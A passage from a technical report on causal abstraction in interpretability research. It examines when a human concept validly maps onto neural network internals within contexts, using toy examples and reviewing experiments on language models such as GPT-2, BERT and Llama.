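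The published definitions partly rule this out. Geiger and colleagues require each value map to be surjective, meaning that every value of the high-level variable comes from at least one low-level setting. A family of definitions called α-abstractions requires the same. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) describes them as letting the modeller pick the relevant low-level variables and any surjective map, with a separate error measure for how well the two models' predictions agree. However, a map can be surjective over all settings and still give only one value within a context, so the concept must also vary within the context. For example, N can be 0, 1 or 2 in the flat as a whole, but only 0 when both heaters are off.

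Requiring every value to occur in the context would be too strict. With the door shut, we can map N to the state of the front heater, and the person's rule T = 12 + 4N holds for N = 0 and N = 1. N = 2 never occurs, so the prediction of 20 degrees goes untested. It still seems reasonable to say the rule works in this context, since changing N changes T by the right amount. Testing this requires at least two values of N.

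### A switch with two positions

A smaller example lets us check every map. The low-level model has inputs A and B, each 0 or 1, and a switch C. The output Y copies A when C = 0, copies B when C = 1, and is fixed at 0 when C = 2. The person's model has one concept, X, which is also 0 or 1, and the rule Y = X.

| A | B | Y when C = 0 | Y when C = 1 | Y when C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
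| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

We leave out the third position for now. Suppose the high-level model keeps C as a separate variable, so X depends only on A and B. Each of the four settings of A and B gives a pair of outputs, one per context, and all four pairs are different. A map with two values must give the same value to at least two of these settings, whose outputs differ in at least one context. So no such map can be valid in both contexts, even if we relax the rule and let Y depend on C as well as X. A concept with four values would work, but it would only rename the pair (A, B).

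Each context has a map that satisfies the rule, X = A when C = 0 and X = B when C = 1. In each context, exactly one of the 16 ways to assign 0 or 1 to the four settings makes Y = X true. The low-level model therefore determines the map, and the interpreter cannot adjust it.

Suppose an experimenter doesn't know about the contexts and looks for a single map. Each interchange intervention copies A and B from the source input and leaves C at its base value. All inputs with C = 0 or C = 1 are equally likely. If X = A, the prediction is the source's A, which is always right when C = 0. When C = 1, the output is the source's B, which equals the source's A half the time. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore 100% when C = 0 and 50% when C = 1, or 75% overall.

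| Map for X | IIA when C = 0 | IIA when C = 1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| B | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 1 only if A and B are both 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A when C = 0, B when C = 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No single map from A and B can score above 75%. A map can be right in both contexts when A and B are equal, but when they differ it can be right in only one. The first and third rows have the same overall score, although the first map is exact in one context and the third is exact in neither.

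The last row assumes that base and source come from the same context. If the experimenter pairs inputs at random, half the pairs will mix contexts. For example, if the base has C = 0 and the source has C = 1, the value of X on the source input is the source's B, but the low-level model will output the source's A, so the two agree only half the time. The overall score falls from 100% to 75%, which is no better than with a single map. Someone testing a pair of local maps this way could easily conclude that the second map added nothing.

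### Making the switch part of the concept

We can use one map instead of two by adding C to the group for X, which becomes {A, B, C}. This piecewise map sets X equal to A when C = 0 and to B when C = 1, so the rule Y = X holds in both contexts.

This changes what X means. If A = 0 and B = 1, moving the switch from 0 to 1 changes X from 0 to 1, even though A and B stay the same. The high-level model also loses C as a separate variable, because the groups in an alignment aren't allowed to overlap. We can no longer use that model to ask what would happen if the context changed and the concept didn't.

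The piecewise map also has a formal problem, because it works only if every intervention on the group sets A, B and C together. Suppose we force C to be 1 and leave A and B free. X could still be 0 or 1, so the rule that derives ω from τ translates this intervention as doing nothing. But the intervention can change X in the low-level model, and the commuting equation then fails. Geiger and colleagues similarly suggest using only interventions that set all the inputs when measuring how closely one model approximates another.

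Whether to accept the piecewise map depends on the person's concept. In the flat, "the number of heaters that are warming this room" is H₁ + C·H₂, and anyone who uses that phrase would expect the number to change when the door shuts. The rule T = 12 + 4N holds for this quantity whether the door is open or shut. "The number of heaters that are on" is a different concept. If someone wanted that number, perhaps to estimate the electricity bill, the piecewise map would give one instead of two when both heaters were on and the door was shut.

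### When no map works

The concept is undefined in the third position because Y is 0 for all four settings of A and B. The rule Y = X then requires X to be 0 for all four, so no map that uses both values of X can satisfy it.

Setting X to 0 whenever C = 2 would make Y = X true in all three contexts, but the abstraction would be vacuously valid in the third. The person's model implies that making X equal to 1 would make Y equal to 1, but in that context one could not make X equal to 1 without moving the switch.

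Relaxing the rule doesn't help either. If we let the rule for this context be "Y = 0, whatever X is", all 14 maps that use both values satisfy the equation, whereas none did before. They include A, B, and the map that is 1 exactly when A and B differ, and we have no reason to prefer any of the 14.

IIA is a poor guide here. The map X = A scores 50%, the same as when C = 1, where a different map would be perfect. The map that gives 1 only when A and B are both 1 scores 75%. The map that sets X to 0 everywhere scores highest, at 100%, even though it carries no information.

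Xia and Bareinboim give a medical example with a similar structure. Patients may take either, both or neither of two doses of a cancer drug. Among patients from wealthy backgrounds, who have better nutrition and care, 90% recover if they take both doses and 10% otherwise. Among the rest, the recovery rate is 10% whatever they take. For the wealthy patients, the only two-valued concept that meets the invariance condition is whether someone took both doses. For the others, every grouping of the dose combinations meets it, because the doses don't affect their recovery rate.

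### Where context-specific independence comes in

When C = 0, the arrow from B to Y vanishes because Y's equation gives the same result for both values of B, whatever A is. The valid map in this context, X = A, depends on the same fact, because it gives the same value to settings that differ only in B. A context-specific independence (CSI) is therefore the "same value, same effects" condition for a map that drops one variable and keeps the others. This equivalence assumes that the dropped variable has no other effect in the high-level model, and that the independence comes from the equation and not from states missing from the data.

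We can thus read the label on an arrow in a labelled directed acyclic graph as a list of contexts in which a map may leave out the arrow's parent variable. This is the most direct connection between the two literatures, but it applies to only one kind of map.

CSI is not necessary for a valid abstraction, because a map can also combine settings without dropping a variable. If Y = A + B, the arrows from A and B to Y never vanish, yet the concept X = A + B is valid in every context. Similarly, *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) explains that a bloc of voters in an election can be represented by its total if political advertisements affect all its members equally.

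Nor does a concept need a vanishing arrow to stop being valid. Suppose someone leaves the connecting door ajar, so that the back heater adds two degrees to the front room instead of four:

T = 12 + 4·H₁ + 2·H₂

With the door ajar, both heaters still affect the temperature, so there is no context-specific independence. But having one heater on now gives 16 or 14 degrees, depending on which heater it is, so the number of heaters on no longer determines T. The map from the heaters to their count is therefore valid only when the door is open, even though the graph has the same arrows in both contexts.

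CSI isn't sufficient for a valid map either. In the switch's third position, both arrows into Y vanish, and the person's concept has no valid map. A vanishing arrow is a good reason to check whether the map should change, but we still have to test the commuting equation.

### Maps that leave states without a value

Beckers and Halpern's total maps give every setting a value, so if C is in the group for X, they would have to set X to 0 or 1 even when C = 2. A worked example from Geiger and colleagues shows why partial maps are useful. In their hand-built network for the hierarchical equality task, two input neurons together represent a shape. Each shape has its own pair of numbers, and the map labels every other pair "Undefined". A total map would have to classify a point halfway between the square's numbers and the triangle's as one shape or the other, and the algorithm gives no basis for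 choosing.

They also adopt the convention that the commuting equation is false when an intervention produces a state with no value. A partial map is therefore not enough to restrict a claim to one context. If we leave X undefined at C = 2 but some allowed interventions end there, the abstraction fails. We have to restrict the interventions as well, which is why the local definition holds C fixed.

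Another option is to give the high-level variable an extra value that means "not applicable". Geiger and colleagues do this in a model of bubble sort, an algorithm that sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbours and swapping any that are in the wrong order. The model has infinitely many variables so it can handle lists of any length. Variables beyond the end of the list take the value ⊥, and any comparison that involves ⊥ also gives ⊥. The extra value is useful here because the later steps depend on where the list ends.

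In the switch, we could likewise set X to ⊥ when C = 2 and add the rule that Y = 0 when X = ⊥. One map then covers all three positions, if each intervention sets A, B and C together. Although ⊥ and 0 have the same effect on Y, we separate them because changing A can turn X from 0 to 1 when C = 0, but no change to A or B can turn ⊥ into 1 when C = 2. The extra value also makes do(X = ⊥) an intervention in the person's model, although it only means moving the switch to its third position. A partial map avoids adding this intervention.

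Xia and Bareinboim use "partial" in another sense, for a model that is correct for some kinds of question and wrong for others. In their cancer example, wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses, and only they benefit from the drug. About 85% of the patients who took both doses recovered, but only 50% would recover if everyone had to take both. A high-level model fitted to the records can match the observed 85% and still wrongly predict 85% recovery if everyone had to take both doses, and restricting the map to a context doesn't prevent this error.

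### Do valid abstractions predict what actions do?

Jørgensen and colleagues raise a more general objection to causal abstraction. An intervention is an operation inside a model, whereas an action is something someone does in the world. A model makes no prediction about an action until we specify which intervention the action counts as, and they call this specification an interpretation. A model is interventionally valid under an interpretation if every action has the effects that the model predicts for the interventions it counts as.

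One natural interpretation counts an action as an intervention only when everything happens as the model predicts. This interpretation is useless because no experiment can refute the model. Suppose a scientist believes that A causes B and predicts that forcing B to be 5 will leave A unchanged. If a colleague does something that makes B equal to 5 and A changes too, the scientist can reply that the colleague must have intervened on A as well. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable-sounding requirements for an interpretation together lead to this circular one, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. They then consider dropping some of the requirements. In one alternative, an action that sets B to 5 can count as do(B = 5) even if it also changes other variables.

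Under this interpretation, abstraction can turn a valid model into an invalid one. Their example has a single low-level variable, a number from 1 to 4, with each value equally likely. The high-level model has two independent binary digits, and the map sends the four numbers to 00, 01, 10 and 11. This satisfies one of Beckers and Halpern's definitions of abstraction. Setting the number to 1 makes the second digit 0, so it counts as setting the second digit to 0. The high-level model then predicts that the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but it is certain to be 0 because 1 maps to 00.

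The reverse can also happen. Suppose X₃ is the sum of X₁, X₂ and some noise, and people can set X₁, X₂ or both. Setting both is treated as setting X₁ alone, so the low-level model wrongly predicts that X₂ will still vary. Replacing X₁ and X₂ with their sum makes the model valid. Yet Beckers and Halpern's definition rejects the sum as an abstraction, because the sum has the same problem as the piecewise map for the switch. Setting X₁ alone leaves the sum free to take any value, so ω would translate this into no intervention, even though it changes the sum.

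The digits example is a limited objection to locally valid abstractions, because it splits one low-level variable between two high-level ones. An alignment doesn't allow this, since each low-level variable belongs to at most one group. But keeping the groups separate doesn't fully answer the objection. Jørgensen and colleagues report a similar failure for a constructive kind of abstraction that allows soft interventions, which replace a variable's equation without necessarily fixing its value.

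The "same value, same effects" condition addresses another part of the objection, that there are many ways to intervene on a coarse variable. Jørgensen and colleagues describe six positions, three on the left and three on the right. The left positions give rewards of +1, −1 and +1, with the −1 nearest the starting point. Someone who goes left and picks a position at random gets +1 two times out of three, while someone who always walks to the nearest left position gets −1 every time. The effect of "going left" depends on how one does it, because "left" groups together positions with different rewards. The condition rules out such concepts by requiring every way of giving a concept a certain value to have the same effects on the variables the high-level model keeps.

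Jørgensen and colleagues worry most about an infinite regress. The map ω specifies which high-level intervention corresponds to each low-level one, but we also need to know which actions count as the low-level interventions. If we answer by introducing a more detailed model, the same question arises about that model. They make an exception for neural networks, because engineers build a network as a causal model and the meaning of setting an activation seems unambiguous. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* similarly notes that the low-level model is perfectly known in this case, and that nobody treats it as an approximation to a truer model.

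The exception seems right for edits to activations, but it doesn't cover everything one might call a context. For example, "the conversation is about medicine" is not an activation, and the many ways to produce such a conversation may leave the network in quite different states. A claim of local validity is easier to defend if C is a variable inside the network, or if the researcher lists the inputs that belong to the context.

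The exception doesn't cover training either. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that developers might try to make a language model more honest by training it with people's ratings of its answers or with a written set of principles. We have no shared intuition about whether these count as the same intervention on "honesty". Even a perfect map from that concept to the model's activations would only show us the effects of editing those activations. We would need separate evidence about how either kind of training changes them.

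A valid abstraction also doesn't guarantee that the network is right about the world. A network that predicts the temperature of the flat may have learned that the back heater adds six degrees when the door is open, but it adds four. If the network's internal variables satisfy the commuting equation for a person's model, that model will correctly predict the network's output after an intervention, but that output will still differ from the thermometer reading.

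## Where have locally valid abstractions been found in neural networks?

A locally valid abstraction needs a context, a map, and a concept that varies within the context. Researchers who study trained networks have usually looked for the context last. They choose an alignment, run many interchange interventions, and then look for the region, or set of inputs, on which the network and the high-level model agree. They still have to ask whether the value of some variable picks out that region.

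A high score in a region may be vacuous. If the concept has the same value on every input there, a swap that has no effect on the network will pass every test. We can check for this by comparing the researchers' score with the score of an "idle swap", which never changes the network's output. The idle-swap scores and the translations into labelled graphs in this section are original to this report.

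### Cliques of inputs

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) looked for the largest set of inputs on which an abstraction holds perfectly. Their networks did natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Every baker eats no bread" contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread". The high-level model compares matching words and phrases in the two sentences and combines the results step by step. One of its intermediate variables is the relation between the two object phrases.

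They took 1,000 sentence pairs and, for each alignment, tried all one million combinations of base and source. They drew a graph with a point for each sentence pair and a line between two points whenever the swap gave the predicted answer in both directions. The abstraction holds perfectly on a set of inputs if a line joins every two of them. Such a set is called a clique, so they looked for the largest one.

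One study compared BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with an older kind of network. After training, BERT answered 88% of new examples correctly, and the older network answered 46% correctly. For almost every intermediate variable, BERT had a clique that covered a significant number of the examples, while the older network's cliques were much smaller. For the object phrases, the best location was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the object's adjective in the first sentence.

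To guard against vacuous cliques, Geiger and colleagues required every clique to contain at least one "impactful" pair, for which the high-level model predicts that the swap will change the answer. A swap that does nothing fails on such a pair, so a clique that meets the requirement cannot be entirely vacuous. But the requirement is weak, because a clique of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs and only one of them has to be impactful.

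The method goes back to *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020). In the simpler of its tasks, two sentences differ by one word, such as "pugs" and "dogs", and a negation reverses the relation between them. About seven million swaps at one location in BERT yielded four sets, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, on which BERT followed the expected algorithm. These sets are far larger than chance would produce. The largest contains only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the data, such as "pug", which suggests that the set is related to meaning. Geiger et al. also mention, but did not test, the possibility that BERT stores the same variable in different places for different inputs. In that case, each set of inputs would need its own map.

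A single failed swap breaks a perfect clique, and a clique of 100 inputs requires 9,900 successful swaps. If each swap succeeded independently 99.9% of the time, the chance that all would succeed would be about 1 in 20,000.

### Several algorithms for one network

Pîslar and colleagues call this requirement too rigid. They tolerate some failures and let different inputs follow different algorithms. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible problems of the form X + Y + Z. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look in every layer for each number alone, each sum of two numbers, and the total.

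Up to layer 4, the network represents the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 only the total is left. In between, X + Y scores better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can combine X with Y before it reaches Z. But no quantity except the total scores perfectly in these layers. The researchers concluded that a single layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

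A combined model divides the inputs into regions and gives each region its own algorithm. In one example, the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is 4, 5 or 6, and adds all three at once when X is larger. The combined model has a variable for each partial result, which is null when not in use. For 2 + 5 + 9, the variable for X + Y is 7 and the variable for Y + Z is null. For 5 + 2 + 9, the first is null and the second is 11.

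The null value plays the same role as the ⊥ in the bubble sort model. We can also draw a combined model as a labelled directed acyclic graph (LDAG) if we add a variable D for the region number. The label on the arrow from X + Y to the output then lists every region except the first. However, the graph is only as informative as D, which may be just a name for a list of inputs.

Some inputs may fit none of the algorithms. These go to a trivial model, which says only that the network computes the total somehow. It is always right and explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure two things:

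- strength, the share of inputs that go to a model other than the trivial one;
- faithfulness, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on those inputs.

Sending every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while sending every input to the same algorithm gives full strength but usually lowers faithfulness. To find combinations in between, the method builds a graph for each algorithm, in which the line between two inputs has a weight of 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one, and 0 if it works in neither. A greedy procedure then adds inputs to a region, starting with the best connected, as long as the average weight stays above a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest region to the corresponding algorithm and starts again on the remaining inputs.

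The paper's small example has eight inputs, two algorithms and a threshold of 0.4. The first algorithm is assigned five inputs, with an average weight of 0.45. The second algorithm's graph has no edges between the remaining three inputs, so they are assigned to the trivial model. The strength is 5/8, or 62.5%.

This procedure only scores swaps between inputs in the same region. That matches the local definition, which holds the context fixed, but a good score doesn't show what happens when the base and source come from different regions.

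At layer 7, combined models covered more of the 1,000 sums than single algorithms did when the threshold for faithfulness was between 0.9 and 1. At 0.8 the difference disappeared. A second task had 64 inputs of the form

OP₁(OP₂(X) B OP₃(Y))

where X and Y are true or false, each OP is either "not" or nothing, and B is "and" or "or". At layer 10, single models covered 50% of the inputs or less with perfect faithfulness. A combination in which the network represents X for some inputs and OP₂(X) for others covered 75%. Another combination reached 88%. It used OP₂ for some inputs and OP₁(OP₂(X)) for others, a quantity that appears if one solves the formula by moving the outer "not" inside the brackets.

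The idle-swap check gives different results for the two tasks. In the sums, changing X always changes the total, so an idle swap passes only between inputs with the same X. Each value of X is shared by 100 inputs, and each value of X + Y by at most 100. An idle swap could therefore give a single algorithm a perfect score on at most 10% of the sums.

In the Boolean task, many swaps should not change the answer. If the formula inside the brackets is "X and false" or "X or true", the answer is the same whatever X is. This covers 32 of the 64 inputs, and on those a swap for X or OP₂(X) that had no effect would be perfectly faithful. A single model could thus reach 50% without the network representing anything. A second model could cover 16 of the other inputs, on which its own variable is constant, bringing the total to 48 inputs, or 75%.

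The swaps in the experiment were not necessarily idle. At the 0.8 threshold every model covered all the inputs, whereas an idle swap for X would average only about 75%. The 88% result is also higher than two models could reach with idle swaps if each has one region. But the 75% result alone doesn't show whether a pair of local abstractions is real or vacuous. Counting only impactful swaps would show which it is.

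### Sorting inputs into buckets

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct search for local abstractions so far. The method has four steps.

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the interpretation.
2. Find an alignment for a high-level variable, by DAS or any other method. The interesting cases have a middling IIA.
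3. Swap every pair of inputs, draw a line where both directions succeed, and look for large groups, or buckets, in which lines join at least 98% of the pairs.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

With the 98% threshold, a single failed pair doesn't rule out a group, as it would with a clique. In a bucket of 100 inputs, up to 99 of the 4,950 pairs can fail. Finding the largest possible group would take too long, so a greedy search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn and repeatedly adds the input that keeps the density highest. It returns the largest group it finds, removes that group, and searches again. The remaining inputs form the last bucket.

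Their first task is a logic puzzle with six tokens, t₀ to t₅. GPT-2 small has to decide whether the following is true:

o₅ = (o₁ and o₂) or o₃

where o₁ means that t₂ and t₄ differ, o₂ that t₀ and t₅ differ, and o₃ that t₁ and t₃ are the same. Each is true half the time. We can write o₄ for "o₁ and o₂". The trained network gets 99.7% of the answers right.

Li and colleagues deliberately started with a hypothesis that was too simple, whose only variable was the answer, o₅. DAS found an imperfect match for o₅ in layer 7, at a position before the end of the prompt, with an IIA of about 0.78. Sorting the inputs gave two buckets, one where o₄ was false and one where it was true. Swaps mostly succeeded within each bucket and failed between them.

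We can explain the 0.78 by supposing that this location carries only o₃. A swap then gives the network o₃ from the source and leaves it with o₄ from the base, whereas under the hypothesis the network should give the source's answer. If the source's o₃ is true, the network's answer and the source's answer are both true. If it is false, the two answers differ whenever the base and source have different values of o₄. Since o₄ is true a quarter of the time, its values differ in 3/8 of the pairs. The source's o₃ is false in half of those, so the swap fails in 3/16 of all pairs. The expected IIA is therefore 13/16, or about 0.81, close to the observed figure. A separate search by Li and colleagues found o₃ at this location.

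The split corresponds to a label in an LDAG. The complete graph for the puzzle has four labelled arrows:

| Arrow | The arrow vanishes when |
|---|---|
| o₃ → o₅ | o₄ is true |
| o₄ → o₅ | o₃ is true |
| o₁ → o₄ | o₂ is false |
| o₂ → o₄ | o₁ is false |

When o₄ is false, the answer is o₃, so a location that carries o₃ can stand for the answer. The answer varies in this context, so an idle swap would score only 50% and the high IIA is informative. When o₄ is true, the first arrow vanishes and the answer is always true. An idle swap would then score 100%, so the high IIA in this bucket is vacuous. Li and colleagues describe the alignment as locally faithful within each bucket. By the stricter standard used here, it is valid when o₄ is false, and we should leave it undefined when o₄ is true, as with the third position of the switch.

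They then repeated the procedure with o₄ as the variable, at an earlier location. The new target bucket contained only inputs for which o₁ was false, and o₄ is always false for those inputs, so this bucket was vacuous too. It still helped them find the missing variable because it pointed to o₁, which the separate search located at the same place. A vacuous bucket can therefore suggest how to improve a hypothesis even though it doesn't support that hypothesis.

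The labels follow from the puzzle's truth table, so the output of any network that always answers correctly is independent of o₃ when o₄ is true. The same truth table fits the formula "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", which has different intermediate steps, so we can't infer from the independence alone which steps the network uses. Li and colleagues conclude that it uses the formula with o₄ as an intermediate step because they found o₄ inside the network, near the end of the prompt, with a nearly perfect score.

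### Positions in a list

Entity binding is closer to what language models do in practice. After reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can answer "Who loves pie?" Earlier studies suggested that it works out where in the list the pie appears and retrieves the name at that position. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that this account works for short lists but fails for items in the middle of long ones.

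The experiment compared the positional mechanism with two alternatives. In the lexical mechanism, the model uses the word in the question to find its partner. In the reflexive mechanism, it uses a pointer to the answer, which it must have retrieved at an earlier step. The experiment used pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer after a swap. For example, the base prompt might read "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and ask what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. If the swap transfers a position, the model will answer "jam", the second item in the base. If it transfers the word "Ann", the model will answer "ale". If it transfers a pointer to the source's answer, the model will answer "pie".

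With 20 groups in the list, position alone controlled the answer for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms had more influence. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues built on the combined models of Pîslar and colleagues, but added the mechanisms together instead of switching between them. Their model gives each item in the list a score with three parts. The positional part is a bell curve centred on the position, and it is wider in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive parts each raise the score of a single item, by an amount that depends on where the item is. The model's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the network's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all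 items as equally likely. Using only a blurred position scored 0.69 to 0.84, so part of the network's trouble in the middle of the list is that it picks a neighbour of the right item.

Li and colleagues applied their method to a similar task, with ten groups such as "John fills a cup with beer". They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and copied the whole activation vector at the end of the question instead of a learned direction. Among 512 sampled prompts that the model had answered correctly, lines joined only 24% of the pairs. Without using any information about where the positional account was supposed to fail, the search put the first three positions and the last one in the target bucket and the six middle positions in the other.

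A rule that uses only these positions picks out a region with an IIA of 90%, in which lines join 81% of the pairs. A classifier that reads the model's internal features does better, with 98% and 97%. (The features come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large number of components, only a few of them active at once.)

This region passes the test for vacuity. The position takes four values there, and if they are equally common, an idle swap would score 25%. The 24% is about what we would see if a swap between two different middle positions hardly ever worked. Pairs with both inputs in the four good positions make up 16% of all pairs, and pairs that share one of the six middle positions make up another 6%, for a total of 22%.

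### The language of a city

In the third task, the model names the language people speak in a given city. Li and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They used a version of DAS to look for a subspace that, when swapped, changes the language the model gives for a city but not its answers about the city's country, continent, latitude, longitude or time zone. On new examples, the best subspace they found had an IIA of only 14.3%.

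About 10% of the pairs in the graph were connected, and the connections clustered by language. One bucket consisted almost entirely of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of around 98%. The remaining cities formed a bucket with a very low IIA.

Language never varies within either of the good buckets, so the rise from 14.3% to 98% is weaker evidence for local abstraction than it seems. If we replace the language of one English-speaking city with that of another, the model should still answer "English". A swap that did nothing would therefore score 100%, slightly better than the real one. Such swaps would also produce much the same graph overall, since they would succeed exactly when two cities share a language. For example, if a quarter of the cities were English-speaking and a sixth Spanish-speaking, pairs within those two languages would make up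 about 9% of all pairs.

Li and colleagues partly agree. They write that the search isolates language only by "collapsing the target representation itself", and that swaps between languages fail. But they also describe the English and Spanish buckets as regions where the representation is highly faithful. A useful test would pool English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities and count only swaps between the two languages. Since those swaps mostly fail, the experiment provides no evidence that the concept of language has a valid map in any region.

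### Regions that a variable picks out

The buckets also differ in what defines them:

| Region | What defines it | Values of the concept | Idle swap | Actual IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, o₄ false | Another variable | True, false | 50% | High |
| Logic, o₄ true | Another variable | True | 100% | High |
| First three positions and last | Four values of the concept itself | Four positions | 25% | 90% |
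| English-speaking cities | One value of the concept itself | English | 100% | About 98% |

Only the logic puzzle has contexts that fit the local definition, in which some other variable has a fixed value. We can state such a context in advance, hold the variable at that value during an intervention, and find new inputs that belong to the context. The puzzle is also the only task in which the boundary coincides with a context-specific independence.

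An abstraction is always vacuous when its region fixes the concept itself at one value, as with the cities, but not when the region allows several values, as with the positions. The positions case is still more like the mountain stream in winter than the flat with its door shut, because the region restricts which values occur without fixing a separate switch. As with the stream, an LDAG can't record this restriction.

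The length of the list would be a better context for entity binding. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite evidence that the positional account explains models' behaviour when there are two or three groups, and they show that it weakens in the middle of the list as the number of groups grows. With the length fixed at three, the position still takes three values, and an idle swap would score about 33%. The boundary between good and bad positions is less stable. When the researchers inserted about 10,000 tokens of filler text, information about position almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. A rule such as "the first three positions and the last" may therefore hold only for certain kinds of prompt.

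Regions that a search finds may have no description. The classifier based on internal features fits the entity-binding results better than the list of positions does, but a person can't use it to judge when to trust the positional account. Researchers can also choose a region to include the swaps that happened to work, a problem discussed in the next section.

A high score on a varying concept is not conclusive either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that DAS can combine a direction that only distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. This concern applies more to the logic puzzle, where the researchers used DAS, than to entity binding, where they copied the whole vector.

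### Different circuits for the same task

Recent work on circuits also supports the idea that networks handle different inputs in different ways, though it doesn't test a human concept. A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the usual methods average over all the examples and return a single circuit, whether or not the network uses a single mechanism.

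To show that a circuit with a high average score can contain two mechanisms, they mixed two tasks that rely on different circuits, addition and entity binding. On their scale, 1 means that a circuit fully reproduces the network's behaviour and 0 means that it does no better than a baseline. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, and nearly all of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits.

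They then compared variants of the same task, for example with different wording or a different number of names. In only 43 of 136 pairs did each variant's circuit work on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In one model, the score of the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list fell from 0.93 on that item to 0.27 on the eighth. This agrees with the experiments on position, although a circuit shows only which parts matter, not what they represent.

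Their remedy is to group examples by how much each connection contributes to the answer before looking for circuits, and to treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms. Unlike the buckets of Li and colleagues, these groups don't depend on a high-level model, so one could find them first and then check whether a concept has a valid map in each.

A circuit's components can also stay the same while the information they carry changes. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt in a task where the model must identify who received something, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The circuits fell into clear clusters, which depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia. When the researchers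 translated the task into other languages, the model reused many of the same components but often sent different signals between them. In terms of alignments, the low-level variables could stay the same across languages while the value map changed.

How much a mechanism seems to vary also depends on the size of the parts we compare. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are consistent across the examples of a task, but that removing one task's circuit damages an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from one example to the next. Two examples may therefore appear to share a mechanism when we compare components but not when we compare neurons, so when we claim that a mechanism changes between contexts, we have to specify the level at which it changes.

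## Can enough contexts make any map look valid?

When swaps in a network keep failing, a researcher can always reply that the concept applies only in some contexts, and nothing so far limits how often they can say this. At the extreme, every input is its own context. The only swap left copies an input's activations onto themselves, which changes nothing, so the network and the high-level model always agree. Every map then passes for every concept, so claiming that a map is valid says nothing about the network.

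Requiring the concept to vary within the context already rules out this extreme case, but contexts of two inputs are almost as bad. Suppose a concept is true for 500 inputs and false for 500, and a separate coin toss for each pair of inputs decides whether swaps between them succeed. We can almost certainly divide the 1,000 inputs into 500 contexts, each with one true input and one false one, so that every swap within a context succeeds. The IIA is then 100%, even though the result of each swap was decided by chance.

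The calculations about chance and contexts in this section are new here, while the theorem and the experiments come from published work.

### How large a region does chance produce?

The searches in the previous section looked for one large region instead of many small ones, but chance produces large regions too. We can represent 1,000 inputs as a graph in which a line joins two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. If a separate fair coin flip decides each line, the probability that all 105 pairs in a particular set of 15 inputs are joined is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. But there are so many sets of 15 that we should expect about 17 of these fully connected sets, or cliques. The expected number of cliques of 16 is only 0.03, so the largest clique will almost always have 15 inputs.

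A perfect region of 15 inputs from such a graph is therefore no larger than chance would produce. Some searches accept regions in which 98% of the pairs agree, but this raises the size expected by chance only to about 16. The share of successful swaps matters much more. If 90% of all pairs in the graph agree at random, the largest perfect region has about 68 inputs.

Real agreement graphs are not random, however, because the 499,500 pairs come from only 1,000 inputs, and anything unusual about one input affects all 999 of its pairs. In a yes-or-no task where the concept is the answer itself and each answer is correct for half of the inputs, an idle swap succeeds exactly when the two inputs have the same answer. About half of the pairs agree, as with the coin, but the graph consists of two cliques of 500. A clique that large would look like overwhelming evidence if we compared it with coin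 tosses, even though the network may represent nothing at the place where we made the swaps.

A fair comparison has to keep this structure. One way is to repeat the whole search twice, once with idle swaps and once with random directions in place of the fitted ones, and see how large a region each produces. Both repeats should use the original search procedure, because a greedy search usually misses the largest clique, in random graphs as well as real ones.

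### Any algorithm in any network

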